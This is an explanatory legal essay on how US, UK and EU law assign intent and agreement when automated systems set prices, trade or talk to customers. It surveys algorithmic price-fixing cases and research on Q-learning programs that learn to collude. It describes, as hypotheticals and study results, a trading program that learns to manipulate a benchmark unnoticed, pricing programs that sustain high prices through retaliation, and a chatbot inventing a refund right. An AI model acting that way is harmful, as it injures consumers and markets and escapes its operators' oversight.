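# How the law assigns intent when automated systems mislead or collude

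## What does the law mean by intent, and when does it require it?

Many legal wrongs depend on what someone meant, knew or agreed to. Two American hotels that charge the same high price break no law unless they agreed on it, and a seller who tells a customer something false commits fraud only if he knew it was false or did not care whether it was. Lawyers call the mental part of a wrong mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind". The idea developed around people, who until recently set prices, placed orders on exchanges and answered customers. Software now does much of this work. Hotels and landlords use programs to set prices, trading firms use them to place and withdraw orders in fractions of a second, and shops and airlines use chatbots to answer questions. Such systems can keep prices high, distort a market or make false statements without anyone wanting them to.

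Courts, regulators and legislatures then have to decide who, if anyone, is responsible for the result. They have reached different conclusions for prices, markets and chatbots, largely because the wrongs in these fields require different states of mind.

### The ladder of mental states

The *Model Penal Code* has the clearest scheme. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, completed it in 1962 as a template for criminal statutes. It defines four grades of guilty mind, and a driver who damages a parked car can illustrate all of them.

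A driver who damages another car acts purposely if the damage is his conscious object, as when he sees a former business partner's car and rams it. He acts knowingly if he is aware that damage is practically certain, even if he doesn't want it. For example, he is boxed in and late for work, and he shoves his way out of the parking space, sure that he will crack the bumper behind him. He acts recklessly if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, such as by racing down an icy street lined with cars when he realises that he may slide into one. He acts negligently if he should have been aware of such a risk but was not, as when he reverses without looking. Under the Model Penal Code, even negligence requires a gross departure from reasonable care, while in an ordinary civil suit any failure to take reasonable care is enough.

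Strict liability lies below all four. A driver whose speedometer has failed, and who sincerely believes he is under the limit, is still speeding.

For automated systems, the important dividing line on this ladder is between recklessness and negligence. A prosecutor must prove something about what the defendant was actually thinking only for recklessness and the levels above it. From negligence down, a court applies an objective standard, meaning it compares the defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, or looks only at the result.

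Under the Code, proof of a higher grade always satisfies a lower one. If a criminal statute is silent about the mental state, the prosecutor must show at least recklessness. A person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes the opposite, so deliberately not checking is a poor defence. Many states have enacted versions of the scheme. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *General requirements of culpability* follows it almost word for word, with "intentionally" in place of "purposely". As *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) points out, federal criminal law has no such general definitions, and the required state of mind varies from statute to statute.

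English judges have mostly declined to define intent for juries, but they extend it to cover much of what the Code calls knowledge. In the standard example, which Ashton takes from the Law Commission, the body that reviews English law, a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not want to kill the passengers, but he knows that they are virtually certain to die if the bomb goes off, and a jury may find that he intended their deaths.

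Intent in this sense covers the means a person chooses as well as the end, whatever their desires or motive. In *Smith* (1960), an English court held that a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt a public official, because the bribe was his means of exposing it. Likewise, a trader who pushes up a price to make a profit intends the higher price, even if he cares only about the profit. A person can also intend an unlikely result, as when an assassin fires from a hopeless distance and happens to kill his target.

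### How courts find a state of mind

Nobody can observe an intention directly, so juries have to infer it. The trial judge in *Moloney*, an English murder case of the 1980s, told the jurors that they could not "take the top of a man's head off and look into his mind" and had to decide what the defendant intended from what he did, what he said and all the circumstances. American juries do the same. In a commercial case, the evidence is typically a series of messages, the timing of a trade, a pattern repeated too often to be chance, or the lack of any innocent reason for doing something costly.

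This is an inference about a fact, and a defendant can rebut it. Ashton notes that the line between the subjective and the objective blurs in practice, since a person who denies having foreseen an obvious consequence is hard to believe. In *DPP v Smith* (1961), the House of Lords went further and treated the natural consequences of an act as intended if a reasonable person would have foreseen them. Critics complained that the decision had made the boundary between murder and manslaughter unclear, and Parliament reversed it in 1967.

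Civil courts inquire less into what a person actually thought. As Ayres and Balkin (2024) describe in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, contract law treats a party as intending whatever a reasonable person would take him to have intended, and tort law (the law of civil wrongs) treats someone who knows that his act is substantially certain to cause an injury as if he had desired that injury.

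The law sometimes requires proof of an actual state of mind because blame depends on it. The same death is murder or manslaughter depending on what the killer had in mind. Another reason is to protect freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court required proof that the speaker had some awareness of how threatening his words were, because people who fear punishment for an honest misjudgement will hold back lawful speech.

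A third reason, which matters more for markets, is that some acts are wrong because of the intent behind them. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, give the example of competition rules against conduct meant to drive rivals out of business. Another example is spoofing, which is placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone trades against it, so that other traders see demand that does not exist. Traders lawfully cancel orders all the time, so only intent distinguishes a spoofer from a trader who changed her mind. Ashton and Franklin conclude that if courts refuse to look for intent in a program, some such laws become unenforceable against it.

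### How a company acquires a mind

The defendant in most of these disputes is a company. A company has no mind, so the law uses rules of attribution, which treat one person's act or knowledge as another's.

American federal law broadly attributes employees' acts to the companies they work for. The rule goes back to the US Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909), which concerned sugar shipments. The published rate from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per hundred pounds for most of the period, and the railroad's traffic managers agreed to refund 5 cents of it so that the sugar would not go by water. Under a federal statute, anything an employee did within the scope of his job was also the act of the railroad. The company objected that a fine would fall on innocent shareholders, but the Court upheld the conviction and the $108,000 fine.

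Federal courts later applied the same rule where no statute spelled it out. The rule, called respondeat superior ("let the master answer"), comes from tort law. Under the US Department of Justice's (2008) guidelines for charging companies, a company can be held liable if an employee or other agent acted within the scope of his duties and meant, at least in part, to benefit the company. The agent's rank is irrelevant. Dervan (2011), a critic of the rule, calls this test "a meager showing" and observes that a low-level rogue employee can make the whole company criminally liable. According to *Corporations, Directors, And Officers*, some states have a narrower rule that covers only directors or senior managers.

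In Britain, by contrast, a company had a guilty mind under the common law only if someone who was its "directing mind and will" had one. In the leading case, *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass*, from the early 1970s, the House of Lords held that the manager of one supermarket was too junior to count as the company. The rule could also defeat prosecutions based on the conduct of much more senior people. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions*, the High Court in *Serious Fraud Office v Barclays* (2018) required that a person have full discretion to act independently of the board in the matter at hand to count as the directing mind and will, and even a director does not automatically qualify.

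Parliament has since replaced most of this in two steps. From December 2023, a company could be guilty of listed economic crimes, including fraud and market abuse, if a senior manager committed them within the actual or apparent scope of his authority. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June 2026, extends that test to every criminal offence. If a senior manager commits an offence within that scope, "the organisation also commits the offence", according to the section as quoted in Gateley's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*. A senior manager is someone with a significant role in running the whole or a substantial part of the business. According to CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, what the role actually involves is likely to matter more than the job title.

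The British rule still covers crimes by fewer people than the American one, but it is now wider in another respect. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) points out that the manager need not have meant to benefit the company, so a firm could in theory be guilty of a fraud that its own manager committed against it. Hargreaves (2026) stresses in *Section 250* that good compliance procedures are no defence either. It is unclear how much this will matter, because prosecutors had not brought any cases under the 2023 version by May 2026.

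Both countries' rules attribute a person's guilty mind to the firm, so someone in the firm must have committed the offence. This requirement is easy to overlook when every employee is human. Lawyers dispute whose knowledge counts and whether a firm can add up what several employees each knew in part, but a program is neither an employee nor a senior manager. The difficulty largely disappears for strict liability offences, which don't require a guilty mind.

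### What each wrong requires

The table summarizes US law on the wrongs that come up most often when automated systems set prices, trade or talk to customers. Courts disagree about borderline cases for several of them.

| Wrong | Main legal source | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
| Price fixing, civil | Sherman Act, Section 1 | An agreement between separate firms ("concerted action"). No further intent to harm competition. |
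| Price fixing, criminal | Sherman Act, Section 1; *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) | An agreement, plus criminal intent. For outright price fixing, knowingly joining the agreement is generally enough. |
| Spoofing | Commodity Exchange Act, as amended in 2010 | Intent, when placing the order, to cancel it before execution. Recklessness is not enough. |
| Manipulation of a commodity price | Commodity Exchange Act; a 2011 rule of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission | Intent to create an artificial price. Under the 2011 rule, which covers deceptive and manipulative schemes, recklessness is enough. |
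| Securities fraud | Securities Exchange Act, Section 10(b), and Rule 10b-5 | Scienter: intent to deceive or manipulate or, in many courts, extreme recklessness. |
| Common-law fraud | Court decisions, varying by state | Knowledge that the statement is false, or reckless indifference to its truth, and intent that the other person rely on it. |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Court decisions, varying by state | Failure to take reasonable care over the truth of the statement. |
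| Deceptive practices | Federal Trade Commission Act, Section 5; similar state laws | Generally none. The statement must be likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. |
| Defamation | State law, within limits set by the First Amendment | For public figures, actual malice: knowing the statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. For private persons, usually negligence. |

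Agreement, in the first two rows, requires a state of mind, though it is not quite one itself. The Supreme Court has described it as a conscious commitment to a common scheme, and two firms that never communicated, even by signal, have made no such commitment.

A false statement can lead to liability at almost every level of fault. A victim who cannot prove fraud may still be able to prove carelessness, and where consumer law applies, she may need to prove neither. Carelessness is not enough to establish price fixing or spoofing.

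### Three cases with no guilty mind

Suppose a hotel owner licenses a pricing program and gives it one instruction, to maximise profit. The hotel across the street runs its own program, and the two owners never speak. Each program tracks the other's prices and adjusts its own. After some months, both hotels' prices have settled well above the old level, because whenever one program cut its price, the other immediately did too, and the cut gained nothing.

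Suppose a fund holds a contract whose payout depends on a benchmark, a reference price calculated from the trades in a short window each afternoon. The fund's trading program has learned by trial and error, with profit as its only measure of success. It starts buying heavily during the window. The purchases lose a little money, but they raise the benchmark, and the contract gains far more than the purchases lose. No one at the fund suggested this or has noticed it.

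In the last case, a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether she can return a coat after two months. The shop's policy allows thirty days, but the chatbot tells her she has ninety, and she buys the coat relying on that answer.

A trader who bought in the window to lift the benchmark would be a manipulator, and a clerk who made up a refund right to close a sale would be a fraudster. When programs do these things, the question is whether the people behind them had a guilty mind, either the developer that built the system or the deployer that put it to use. If one of them wanted the harmful result, Ashton writes, the case is simple, since using a program to commit a crime is like using any other tool. If neither did, the law on accomplices does not help, because it makes one person answer for another's crime, and a program cannot commit a crime. Ashton calls the result a responsibility gap, meaning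 a harm for which no one is criminally responsible.

The gap is smallest for the coat, since the customer can rely on negligence or consumer law instead of fraud. The fund's position is more doubtful. Recklessness might be enough under the 2011 rule if the scheme falls within it and someone at the fund knew the program could end up manipulating the benchmark but ran it anyway. Recklessness would not be enough for the hotels, because being reckless about high prices is not the same as agreeing on them. That problem existed before pricing software. Two human managers who reached the same prices by reading each other's signs across the street would not have broken Section 1 either. Economists call this tacit collusion, and American law has long tolerated it, partly on the assumption that it is hard to sustain without talking.

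Ayres and Balkin fear that rules that depend on intention "might immunize the use of AI programs from liability", and propose holding the people who build and use the programs to objective standards instead. Where liability depends on what a firm's people actually knew, a firm that never examines how its program makes money is also in some ways safer than one that does. The Code's rule about high probability covers a manager who suspects the truth and avoids confirming it, but not one who never had cause to suspect anything.

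## When rivals use the same pricing software, have they agreed to fix prices?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. In price-fixing cases, the required agreement plays largely the same role that intent plays in fraud cases. A plaintiff has to show a "meeting of minds", so it matters what the firms' managers knew and accepted, but not why they accepted it. Competitors who fix a price to survive a recession are as liable as those who do it out of greed.

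Price fixing among competitors is illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn it without first studying the market. As Judge Bea (2025) explains in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, once a plaintiff proves such an agreement, the court need not ask what the parties intended or what effect the agreement had. Courts judge most other business agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. These cases are much harder for plaintiffs, who usually have to define a market and show that the defendants had power over it.

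### People who agreed first and wrote the code afterwards

In 2015, the Justice Department charged David Topkins, an executive at a company that sold posters on Amazon Marketplace, where outside sellers set their own prices. Many of these sellers used off-the-shelf pricing software. According to the formal charge, called an *Information*, the software collected competitors' prices for a product and then applied rules the seller had set.

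From about September 2013 to January 2014, Topkins and others fixed the prices of certain posters. According to the Justice Department's *Plea Agreement* (2015), Topkins discussed prices with representatives of other poster sellers. The conspirators then chose algorithms to coordinate their price changes. They also wrote code instructing the software to set prices "in conformity with this agreement", as the department put it (quoted in PYMNTS's *Justice Department Pursues First Case Of Online Price Fixing*). Topkins agreed to pay a $20,000 fine and cooperate with the investigation. The Justice Department's *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged* calls the case the antitrust division's first criminal prosecution of a conspiracy specifically targeting e-commerce.

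The software did not change the legal analysis, because the sellers had agreed in conversation and used the code to carry out their agreement. Cases are harder when competitors have had no such conversation, but each signs up separately for the same pricing program and prices then rise.

### The wheel and its rim

Lawyers describe these arrangements as a wheel. The software company is the hub, and the competing firms are the spokes, each with its own contract with the hub. The rim is an agreement among the competitors. Without a rim, the firms have only separate contracts with the same supplier, and the per se rule does not apply.

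Competitors can reach an agreement with one another without meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors and asked them to make cheaper cinemas charge at least 25 cents for films after their first run. The letter named all eight, so each distributor knew that the others had received the same request. A distributor that complied alone risked losing business, but it was safe if they all did. They largely complied, and the US Supreme Court found a conspiracy without proof that they had spoken to one another. It was enough that each knew of the invitation to act together and accepted it.

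Most plaintiffs have no such letter and must rely on circumstantial evidence. They start with parallel conduct, such as prices that rise together. This is never enough by itself, because competitors often respond the same way to the same conditions or simply follow each other. Courts therefore also require "plus factors", further facts that point to an agreement. The Third Circuit listed three main kinds in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026): a motive to conspire, conduct that would be irrational for a firm in a competitive market, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as assurances exchanged between competitors.

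The first two kinds of evidence are weaker in a market with only a few sellers, where they may reflect only tacit collusion, so the third kind tends to decide these cases.

Many rulings on pricing software decide a motion to dismiss, which defendants file at the start of a lawsuit. At this stage, the judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks only whether they make an illegal agreement plausible. If they do, the plaintiffs can demand the defendants' documents and computer code, but they still have to prove that the defendants agreed to fix prices.

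### Las Vegas

In the first case in which a federal appeals court considered the question, people who had rented rooms on the Las Vegas Strip sued several casino-hotel owners, including Caesars, Wynn and Treasure Island, along with Cendyn, which supplied the hotels' pricing software. Cendyn's main product, GuestRev, continuously takes in a hotel's prices and occupancy and recommends room rates at least once a day. A hotel can set it to "autopilot", which sends the rates straight to the hotel's system. Employees need special permission to override a recommendation, but the hotel does not have to accept it. The hotels adopted the software one at a time over about ten years, starting with Caesars in 2004.

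The plaintiffs made two claims. The first was that the hotels had formed a hub-and-spoke conspiracy by agreeing among themselves to use the software and follow its recommendations. The trial judge dismissed this claim because the alleged facts did not suggest an agreement among the hotels. The plaintiffs gave up their appeal on it, so the appeal judges had to assume that the hotels had not agreed with one another. The second claim was that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn, taken together, had raised prices.

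On that assumption, the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, upheld the dismissal in August 2025. Bea reasoned that a licence requires the hotel to pay and Cendyn to supply software, but doesn't restrict what the hotel charges. He compared Cendyn to a tax adviser, who may affect a hotel's profits but plays no part in providing its rooms.

He also argued that getting advice from the same source does not make competitors less eager to compete. Suppose a research firm tells several hotels that guests like to sleep late after a night in the casino. The hotels may all start selling late check-out, and guests may pay more as a result, but each hotel still wants to take guests from the others. If the law forbade this, no business could use a supplier that its competitors already used.

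Bea wrote in footnotes that the analysis might change if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information among them. The plaintiffs alleged that every hotel gave Cendyn its confidential information, but not that Cendyn used one hotel's data to advise another. Bea added that the freedom to reject recommendations would not protect hotels that had agreed with each other to follow them. He left open whether a firm restrains trade if it independently gives an outsider binding control over its prices. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in April 2026.

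### Atlantic City

Three months later, on 29 July 2026, the Third Circuit reached the opposite result in a case about the same software. Guests at Atlantic City casino-hotels had sued Cendyn and the owners of hotels including Caesars, Borgata, Tropicana and Hard Rock. A New Jersey trial judge had dismissed the case in 2024, largely following the trial judge in Las Vegas. She noted that the hotels had signed up over 14 years and still had the final say on prices, and she found no adequate allegation that Cendyn pooled their data. The Third Circuit reversed her decision. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), it was the first federal appeals court to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss.

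The biggest difference from the Las Vegas case was the Atlantic City plaintiffs' allegation that the software combines confidential data from different hotels. They say that each hotel's system continuously sends the software its current prices and occupancy. The software allegedly uses the combined data to recommend a rate to each hotel several times a day, and uploads the rate automatically. Staff are supposed to override it only in cases of "need and extreme circumstances", and Cendyn scores each hotel on how often it does so. The plaintiffs allege that the hotels accept the recommendations 90% of the time.

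The plaintiffs also allege that every hotel knew the recommendations drew on its competitors' confidential data, and knew that the competitors knew this too. They say Cendyn told the hotels that they would all get higher prices if they all used the software. In 2020, a Cendyn executive urged hotels in a trade publication to avoid a "race to the bottom" when competition became fierce. The judges thought this shared understanding could supply the missing rim, meaning an agreement among the hotels themselves.

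The plaintiffs' evidence of parallel conduct came mostly from state gaming regulators. Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' combined occupancy fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%. In 2022, they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. By 2019, average daily rates had risen by about $15 at Bally's and $60 at Tropicana. Hard Rock, which opened in 2018, does not fit the pattern, because its prices showed no clear trend and its occupancy mostly rose.

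Higher prices and more empty rooms are especially odd for a casino-hotel, which makes much of its money from guests who gamble. The judges cited state reports in which gambling brought in about 72% of the industry's revenue in 2017 and rooms only 11%. A hotel losing guests would normally cut its rates to bring gamblers back, unless it knew its competitors would keep theirs high. The judges wrote that they could "think of no other explanation" than collusion.

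This seems too strong, because the judges had themselves explained that a few large sellers can keep prices high just by watching each other. In the 2019 report, gambling was down to about 55% of revenue and rooms were up to 19%, so hotels may also have had independent reasons to charge more for rooms.

The data sharing is better evidence, because tacit collusion does not explain it. A hotel can see its competitors' advertised rates on its own, but it gives up an advantage if it shares its confidential prices and occupancy with a program that also recommends prices to its competitors. Sharing them makes sense mainly if the competitors do the same and no one uses the information to undercut the others. The judges wrote that firms rarely have legitimate reasons to do this in the circumstances the plaintiffs describe. Exchanging information is not illegal per se, but it can help prove a price-fixing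 agreement.

The hotels' other defences did not persuade the court. The hotels had adopted the software at different times over 14 years, but the judges said the alleged conspiracy was their continued use of it from mid-2018, when they all had it, not their decisions to sign up. They added that software that learns from data might be able to coordinate prices only once enough competitors had joined. The trial judge had wanted more detail about how the program exchanged information, but the plaintiffs could not be expected to explain a secret program before seeing it. The hotels' final say over prices did not defeat the claim, because conspirators who sometimes depart from an agreed price have still agreed on it. A claim might well fail if hotels routinely ignored the recommendations, but the plaintiffs alleged that these hotels rarely did.

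The judges also borrowed a test that Maureen Ohlhausen proposed in 2017 as acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies. She asked people to imagine "a guy named Bob" in place of the algorithm. If Bob isn't allowed to collect confidential pricing plans from every firm in a market and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably isn't either.

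The test makes the technology easier to understand, but the answer depends on what Bob does with the information. A consultant who advises ten hotels separately, using each hotel's own figures and public prices, is much closer to the tax adviser in the Las Vegas case.

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that supported the hotels, raised a related objection. It asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using spreadsheets with the same pricing formula, or manufacturers by using the same forecasting software to decide how much to produce. The judges agreed that courts should not outlaw a program just because a whole industry uses it. But they distinguished independent use of the same tool from the scheme the plaintiffs described, in which hotels sent confidential data to the hub and received prices that each was confident the others would not undercut.

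The court stressed that pricing algorithms are not inherently wrong, but worried that they let firms coordinate without communicating and detect price cuts immediately. The economics is less settled than that worry suggests. The opinion itself cites Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker (2019), who found that better demand forecasts can make firms more tempted to undercut each other when customers are willing to pay high prices.

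### Do the two decisions conflict?

Arnold & Porter argues that the Ninth and Third Circuit decisions are largely reconcilable, and on the law the firm is right. The Ninth Circuit assumed there was no agreement among the competitors (the "rim") because the plaintiffs had abandoned that claim, while the Third Circuit asked whether the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged one. Judge Bea had also said that sharing confidential data might lead to a different result. Neither court held that competitors break the law merely by using the same software.

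Arnold & Porter also point to a less convincing difference, in how closely the hotels had to follow the recommendations. Both sets of plaintiffs relied on a 90% acceptance rate that Cendyn had advertised, and both described a system of override permissions. Hotels in both cities could reject a recommendation. Bea thought a hotel might accept most recommendations because it trusted them or because accepting them was convenient, whereas the Third Circuit saw the acceptance rate as evidence of a commitment.

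The two courts also reacted differently to rising prices and falling occupancy. The Las Vegas plaintiffs complained that hotels had stopped trying to fill their rooms and charged more to fewer guests. Bea replied that firms are supposed to maximise profit. The Third Circuit thought a similar change suggested collusion. Courts could therefore agree on the legal test and still disagree about whether particular hotels had met it. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, suggest that the Third Circuit's ruling could lead to Supreme Court review.

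The most important factual question, whether the software pooled competitors' data, is still open. The two groups of plaintiffs described the same products, but only one group alleged pooling. The Third Circuit expressly made no finding about how the software works.

### What the source code showed

Another company, Yardi, sells property management software, including a program called RENTmaximizer, later renamed Revenue IQ, that recommends rents to landlords. Tenants sued Yardi and its clients on similar theories in federal court in Seattle and in a California state court, and one of the courts got to examine how the program worked.

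The Seattle case, *Duffy v. Yardi Systems, Inc.* in the Western District of Washington, involved ten owners or operators of apartment buildings. Judge Robert Lasnik refused to dismiss it in December 2024, using the idea from the 1939 cinema case that firms can agree by accepting an invitation. According to Holland & Knight (2024), he reasoned that the software could work as advertised only if each client disclosed its confidential prices and inventory. Yardi had invited landlords to join by promising higher rents, and they had accepted. Morgan Lewis's *US District Court Denies Motion to Dismiss Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims* (2024) adds that he thought the tenants had adequately alleged that landlords understood they would benefit from giving Yardi their data only if their competitors did the same.

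It did not matter either that the landlords had never met as a group. MLex's *Yardi, multifamily property managers fail to get US antitrust claims dismissed* (2024) quotes Lasnik as writing that using an intermediary does not "preclude the existence of an agreement or change its unlawful nature". He also treated the alleged scheme as a per se violation. Bloomberg Law's *Yardi Systems Loses Bid to Toss Algorithm Price-Fixing Suit* (2024) contrasts his decision with two other rulings in similar cases.

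The California case, *Mach v. Yardi Systems, Inc.*, began the same way. Judge Michael Markman of the Alameda County Superior Court let it go forward on grounds similar to Lasnik's, and the parties agreed to first investigate how the software used its customers' data. Yardi handed over its source code. In October 2025, Markman ruled for Yardi without a trial.

The tenants had alleged a "give to get" deal, in which landlords gave Yardi their confidential rents and got back recommendations that drew on other landlords' rents. The code did not support this claim. Landlords entered their rents, but the program could not use one landlord's entries to recommend a price to another.

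The program did get some information about competitors from Yardi's agents, who telephoned landlords, pretended to be looking for an apartment and wrote down the rents. A landlord using the program could choose three to five comparable buildings for each type of apartment, and their rents could affect the program's recommendations. Markman considered this the opposite of a conspiracy, because Yardi was tricking landlords into giving information they had not agreed to share.

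One feature did use aggregated data. It applied nationwide seasonal trends, which reflected prices among many other things, to help a landlord predict how many apartments would be available in 30 days. Markman did not consider this evidence of a price-fixing agreement.

The tenants then changed their argument, saying that it did not matter what data the program used because the landlords had accepted Yardi's invitation to adopt the same program in order to "beat the market". Markman rejected this too. He found no evidence of an agreement among the landlords, and Bea's opinion had persuaded him that using the same software was not one. He added that if he was wrong, the tenants would probably face the rule of reason and have to prove market power across California's rental market, which he thought would be exceptionally difficult.

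The two Yardi rulings are consistent because they came at different stages. Lasnik had to assume that landlords shared confidential data through the program, while Markman had evidence that they could not. Markman's decision is a warning to other plaintiffs whose claims depend on how a program works, including those in the Atlantic City case.

Using source code to settle whether the landlords agreed is still somewhat odd, because an agreement depends on what they understood and committed to. If they believed the program pooled their data, and joined on the understanding that nobody would undercut anyone, they might have had an agreement even if the program never pooled anything. The tenants had no emails showing such an understanding and relied on the software's design to prove it, so their case failed when the design turned out to be different.

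Similar lawsuits against RealPage, which also recommends rents, have lasted longer. In 2023, a federal judge in Tennessee allowed renters' claims to go ahead, largely because each landlord allegedly gave RealPage confidential data knowing that its competitors did the same. Unlike Lasnik, he applied the rule of reason. RealPage denies breaking the law and has settled some of the lawsuits, including one by the Justice Department, according to Claims Journal's *AI Pricing Lawsuit Against McDonald's Raises New Antitrust Questions* (2026). Law360's *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks* reports that the Tennessee judge would not let state attorneys general join talks on a further settlement but was willing to consider their objections. Another federal court dismissed a hotel case, *Segal v. Amadeus*, in March 2026.

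### Europe: keeping quiet can be enough

European Union law makes it easier to prove that firms acted together. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Firms can engage in a concerted practice by knowingly replacing the risks of competition with cooperation, even if they never make a deal.

The leading case on shared software, *Eturas* (2016), concerned a Lithuanian online booking system used by many travel agencies. In 2009, the system's administrator sent the agencies a message through the system saying it would cap online discounts at 3%. It then changed the software so an agency had to take extra steps to offer a bigger discount. Lithuania's competition authority fined the company behind the system and 30 agencies. Many of the agencies objected that they had never agreed to anything, and some said they had not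 read the message.

The EU's Court of Justice held that a national court could presume that an agency took part if the agency knew the message's contents and did nothing. The agency could rebut this by publicly distancing itself from the cap, reporting it to the authorities or providing other evidence, such as proof that it had regularly given discounts bigger than the cap allowed. The message alone did not prove that an agency knew about the cap, because agencies are presumed innocent. A court could infer that an agency knew if other evidence supported that conclusion, but it had to give the agency a realistic chance to show otherwise.

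American law has no general rule that a firm must distance itself from a plan it has heard about. Bea wrote that the Las Vegas hotels would not have broken the law even if each had known that its competitors were using the same software. *Eturas* does not establish that they would have broken EU law either, because the Lithuanian agencies had received notice of a specific limit on discounts, not just learned that a competitor had bought the same program. But a casino-hotel that received a message from Cendyn proposing a common minimum rate, and kept using the software without objecting, would be much more likely to be liable under the European rule. If hotels used separate programs that learned to match each other's prices, there would be no common message to know about.

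### Are two McDonald's restaurants competitors?

In October 2026, a regular customer sued McDonald's in federal court in Illinois over its AI-enhanced pricing tool, which recommends prices to franchisees. Franchisees own and operate about 95% of the company's 14,000 American restaurants. The plaintiff alleges that the tool uses information that competing franchisees would not normally share, such as each restaurant's sales (Durbin, 2026, *McDonald's sued over AI tool that recommends prices to US franchisees*). The plaintiff also says that McDonald's pressures franchisees to follow the recommendations and that this has raised menu prices.

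McDonald's says that the tool is optional, that it has used one for more than a decade and that franchisees set their own prices. Franchisees do not always follow the company's proposals. In August, its chief executive said that only 60% of its American restaurants were offering its menu of ten items under $3. Because that figure is for a menu promotion, it is weak evidence of how often restaurants accept the pricing tool's recommendations.

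Even if the restaurants nearly always accept the software's recommended prices, the plaintiff must show that they are competitors who could form the rim of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. Claims Journal reports that this appears to be the first such lawsuit about franchises of a single brand. Daniel Francis, who teaches antitrust law at New York University, told its reporter that McDonald's restaurants compete with other chains and not with each other "in any plausible sense". The plaintiff responds that independent owners should be competing on price, and he says he noticed different prices at the McDonald's restaurants near his home. But an owner with no nearby competitor might charge more with or without a conspiracy.

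## What if pricing programs learn to keep prices high on their own?

In the lawsuits over Cendyn, Yardi and McDonald's, the plaintiffs could point to a company that dealt with every competitor. The two hotels across the street from each other, described earlier, have no such company between them, but their separate programs still keep prices high.

Economists had worked out how such tacit collusion could last between human managers decades before anyone automated it.

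### When undercutting does not pay

Suppose two hotels each earn $10,000 a week when they compete hard and $15,000 when both keep their prices high. If one undercuts the other for a week, it fills its rooms and earns $24,000. If each hotel considered only that week, it would undercut the other.

But the hotels compete every week. Suppose each keeps its price high as long as the other does, and permanently goes back to competing hard if the other ever undercuts. A hotel that undercuts gains $9,000 that week and loses $5,000 in every later week.

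Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the hotel values later profits. Economists express this as a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9, a dollar next week is worth 90 cents today, and a dollar the week after is worth 81 cents. Writing the discount factor as δ and counting in thousands, keeping the price high is worth 15/(1 − δ) in total, and undercutting is worth 24 + 10δ/(1 − δ). The first is at least as large as the second when

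δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit)

which here is (24 − 15)/(24 − 10), or about 0.64. At a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the price high is worth 150 and undercutting 114, so the high price lasts. At 0.5, the figures are 30 and 34, and it collapses.

Interest rates alone would rarely push a firm below that threshold. At 10% a year, the weekly discount factor is about 0.998. The usual obstacle to collusion is that a rival may not notice a price cut for a while, or may mistake a slow season for one. Collusion is also harder with more competitors, because each gets a smaller share of the collusive profit and can take more customers by undercutting. Software that checks rivals' prices every few minutes largely removes the delay in noticing price cuts.

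The formula gives the condition under which high prices can last, but it doesn't show how two firms that never speak would arrive at them.

### Sellers that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple pricing programs could learn to keep prices high on their own. They used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward.

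Two simulated firms each sold one product, and each used a program that chose among 15 prices every round. Each program kept a table with 225 rows, one for every pair of prices the two firms could have charged in the previous round, and 15 columns, one for each price it could charge next. Each cell held an estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price after that pair. After every round, the program adjusted one cell using the profit it had just made. It began by picking prices at random and gradually shifted to the price with the highest estimate. The programs had no information about demand, no instruction to cooperate and no way to communicate.

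The researchers measured the result with a profit-gain index:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

An index of 0 means the firms compete fully, and 1 means they earn as much as if one owner controlled both. If each hotel in the example could earn at most $15,000 a week, an index of 0.85 would mean a weekly profit of $14,250.

The average index was between 70% and 90%, depending on how the researchers configured the learning process. In the version they studied most closely, it was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

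The researchers checked whether prices were high simply because the programs had learned poorly. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot retaliate, made only modest extra profits. When the researchers cut the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, below the threshold of about 0.40 for this market, the index fell to 16%, and most of that could come from rounding prices to the nearest of the 15 allowed.

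After prices had settled, the researchers also forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The other program cut its own price in the next round, and in most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. The program that undercut lost money in more than 95% of cases, typically 3–4% of its discounted profits. For economists this was the main result, because they define collusion as high prices sustained by the threat of punishment.

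### Punishment or reflex?

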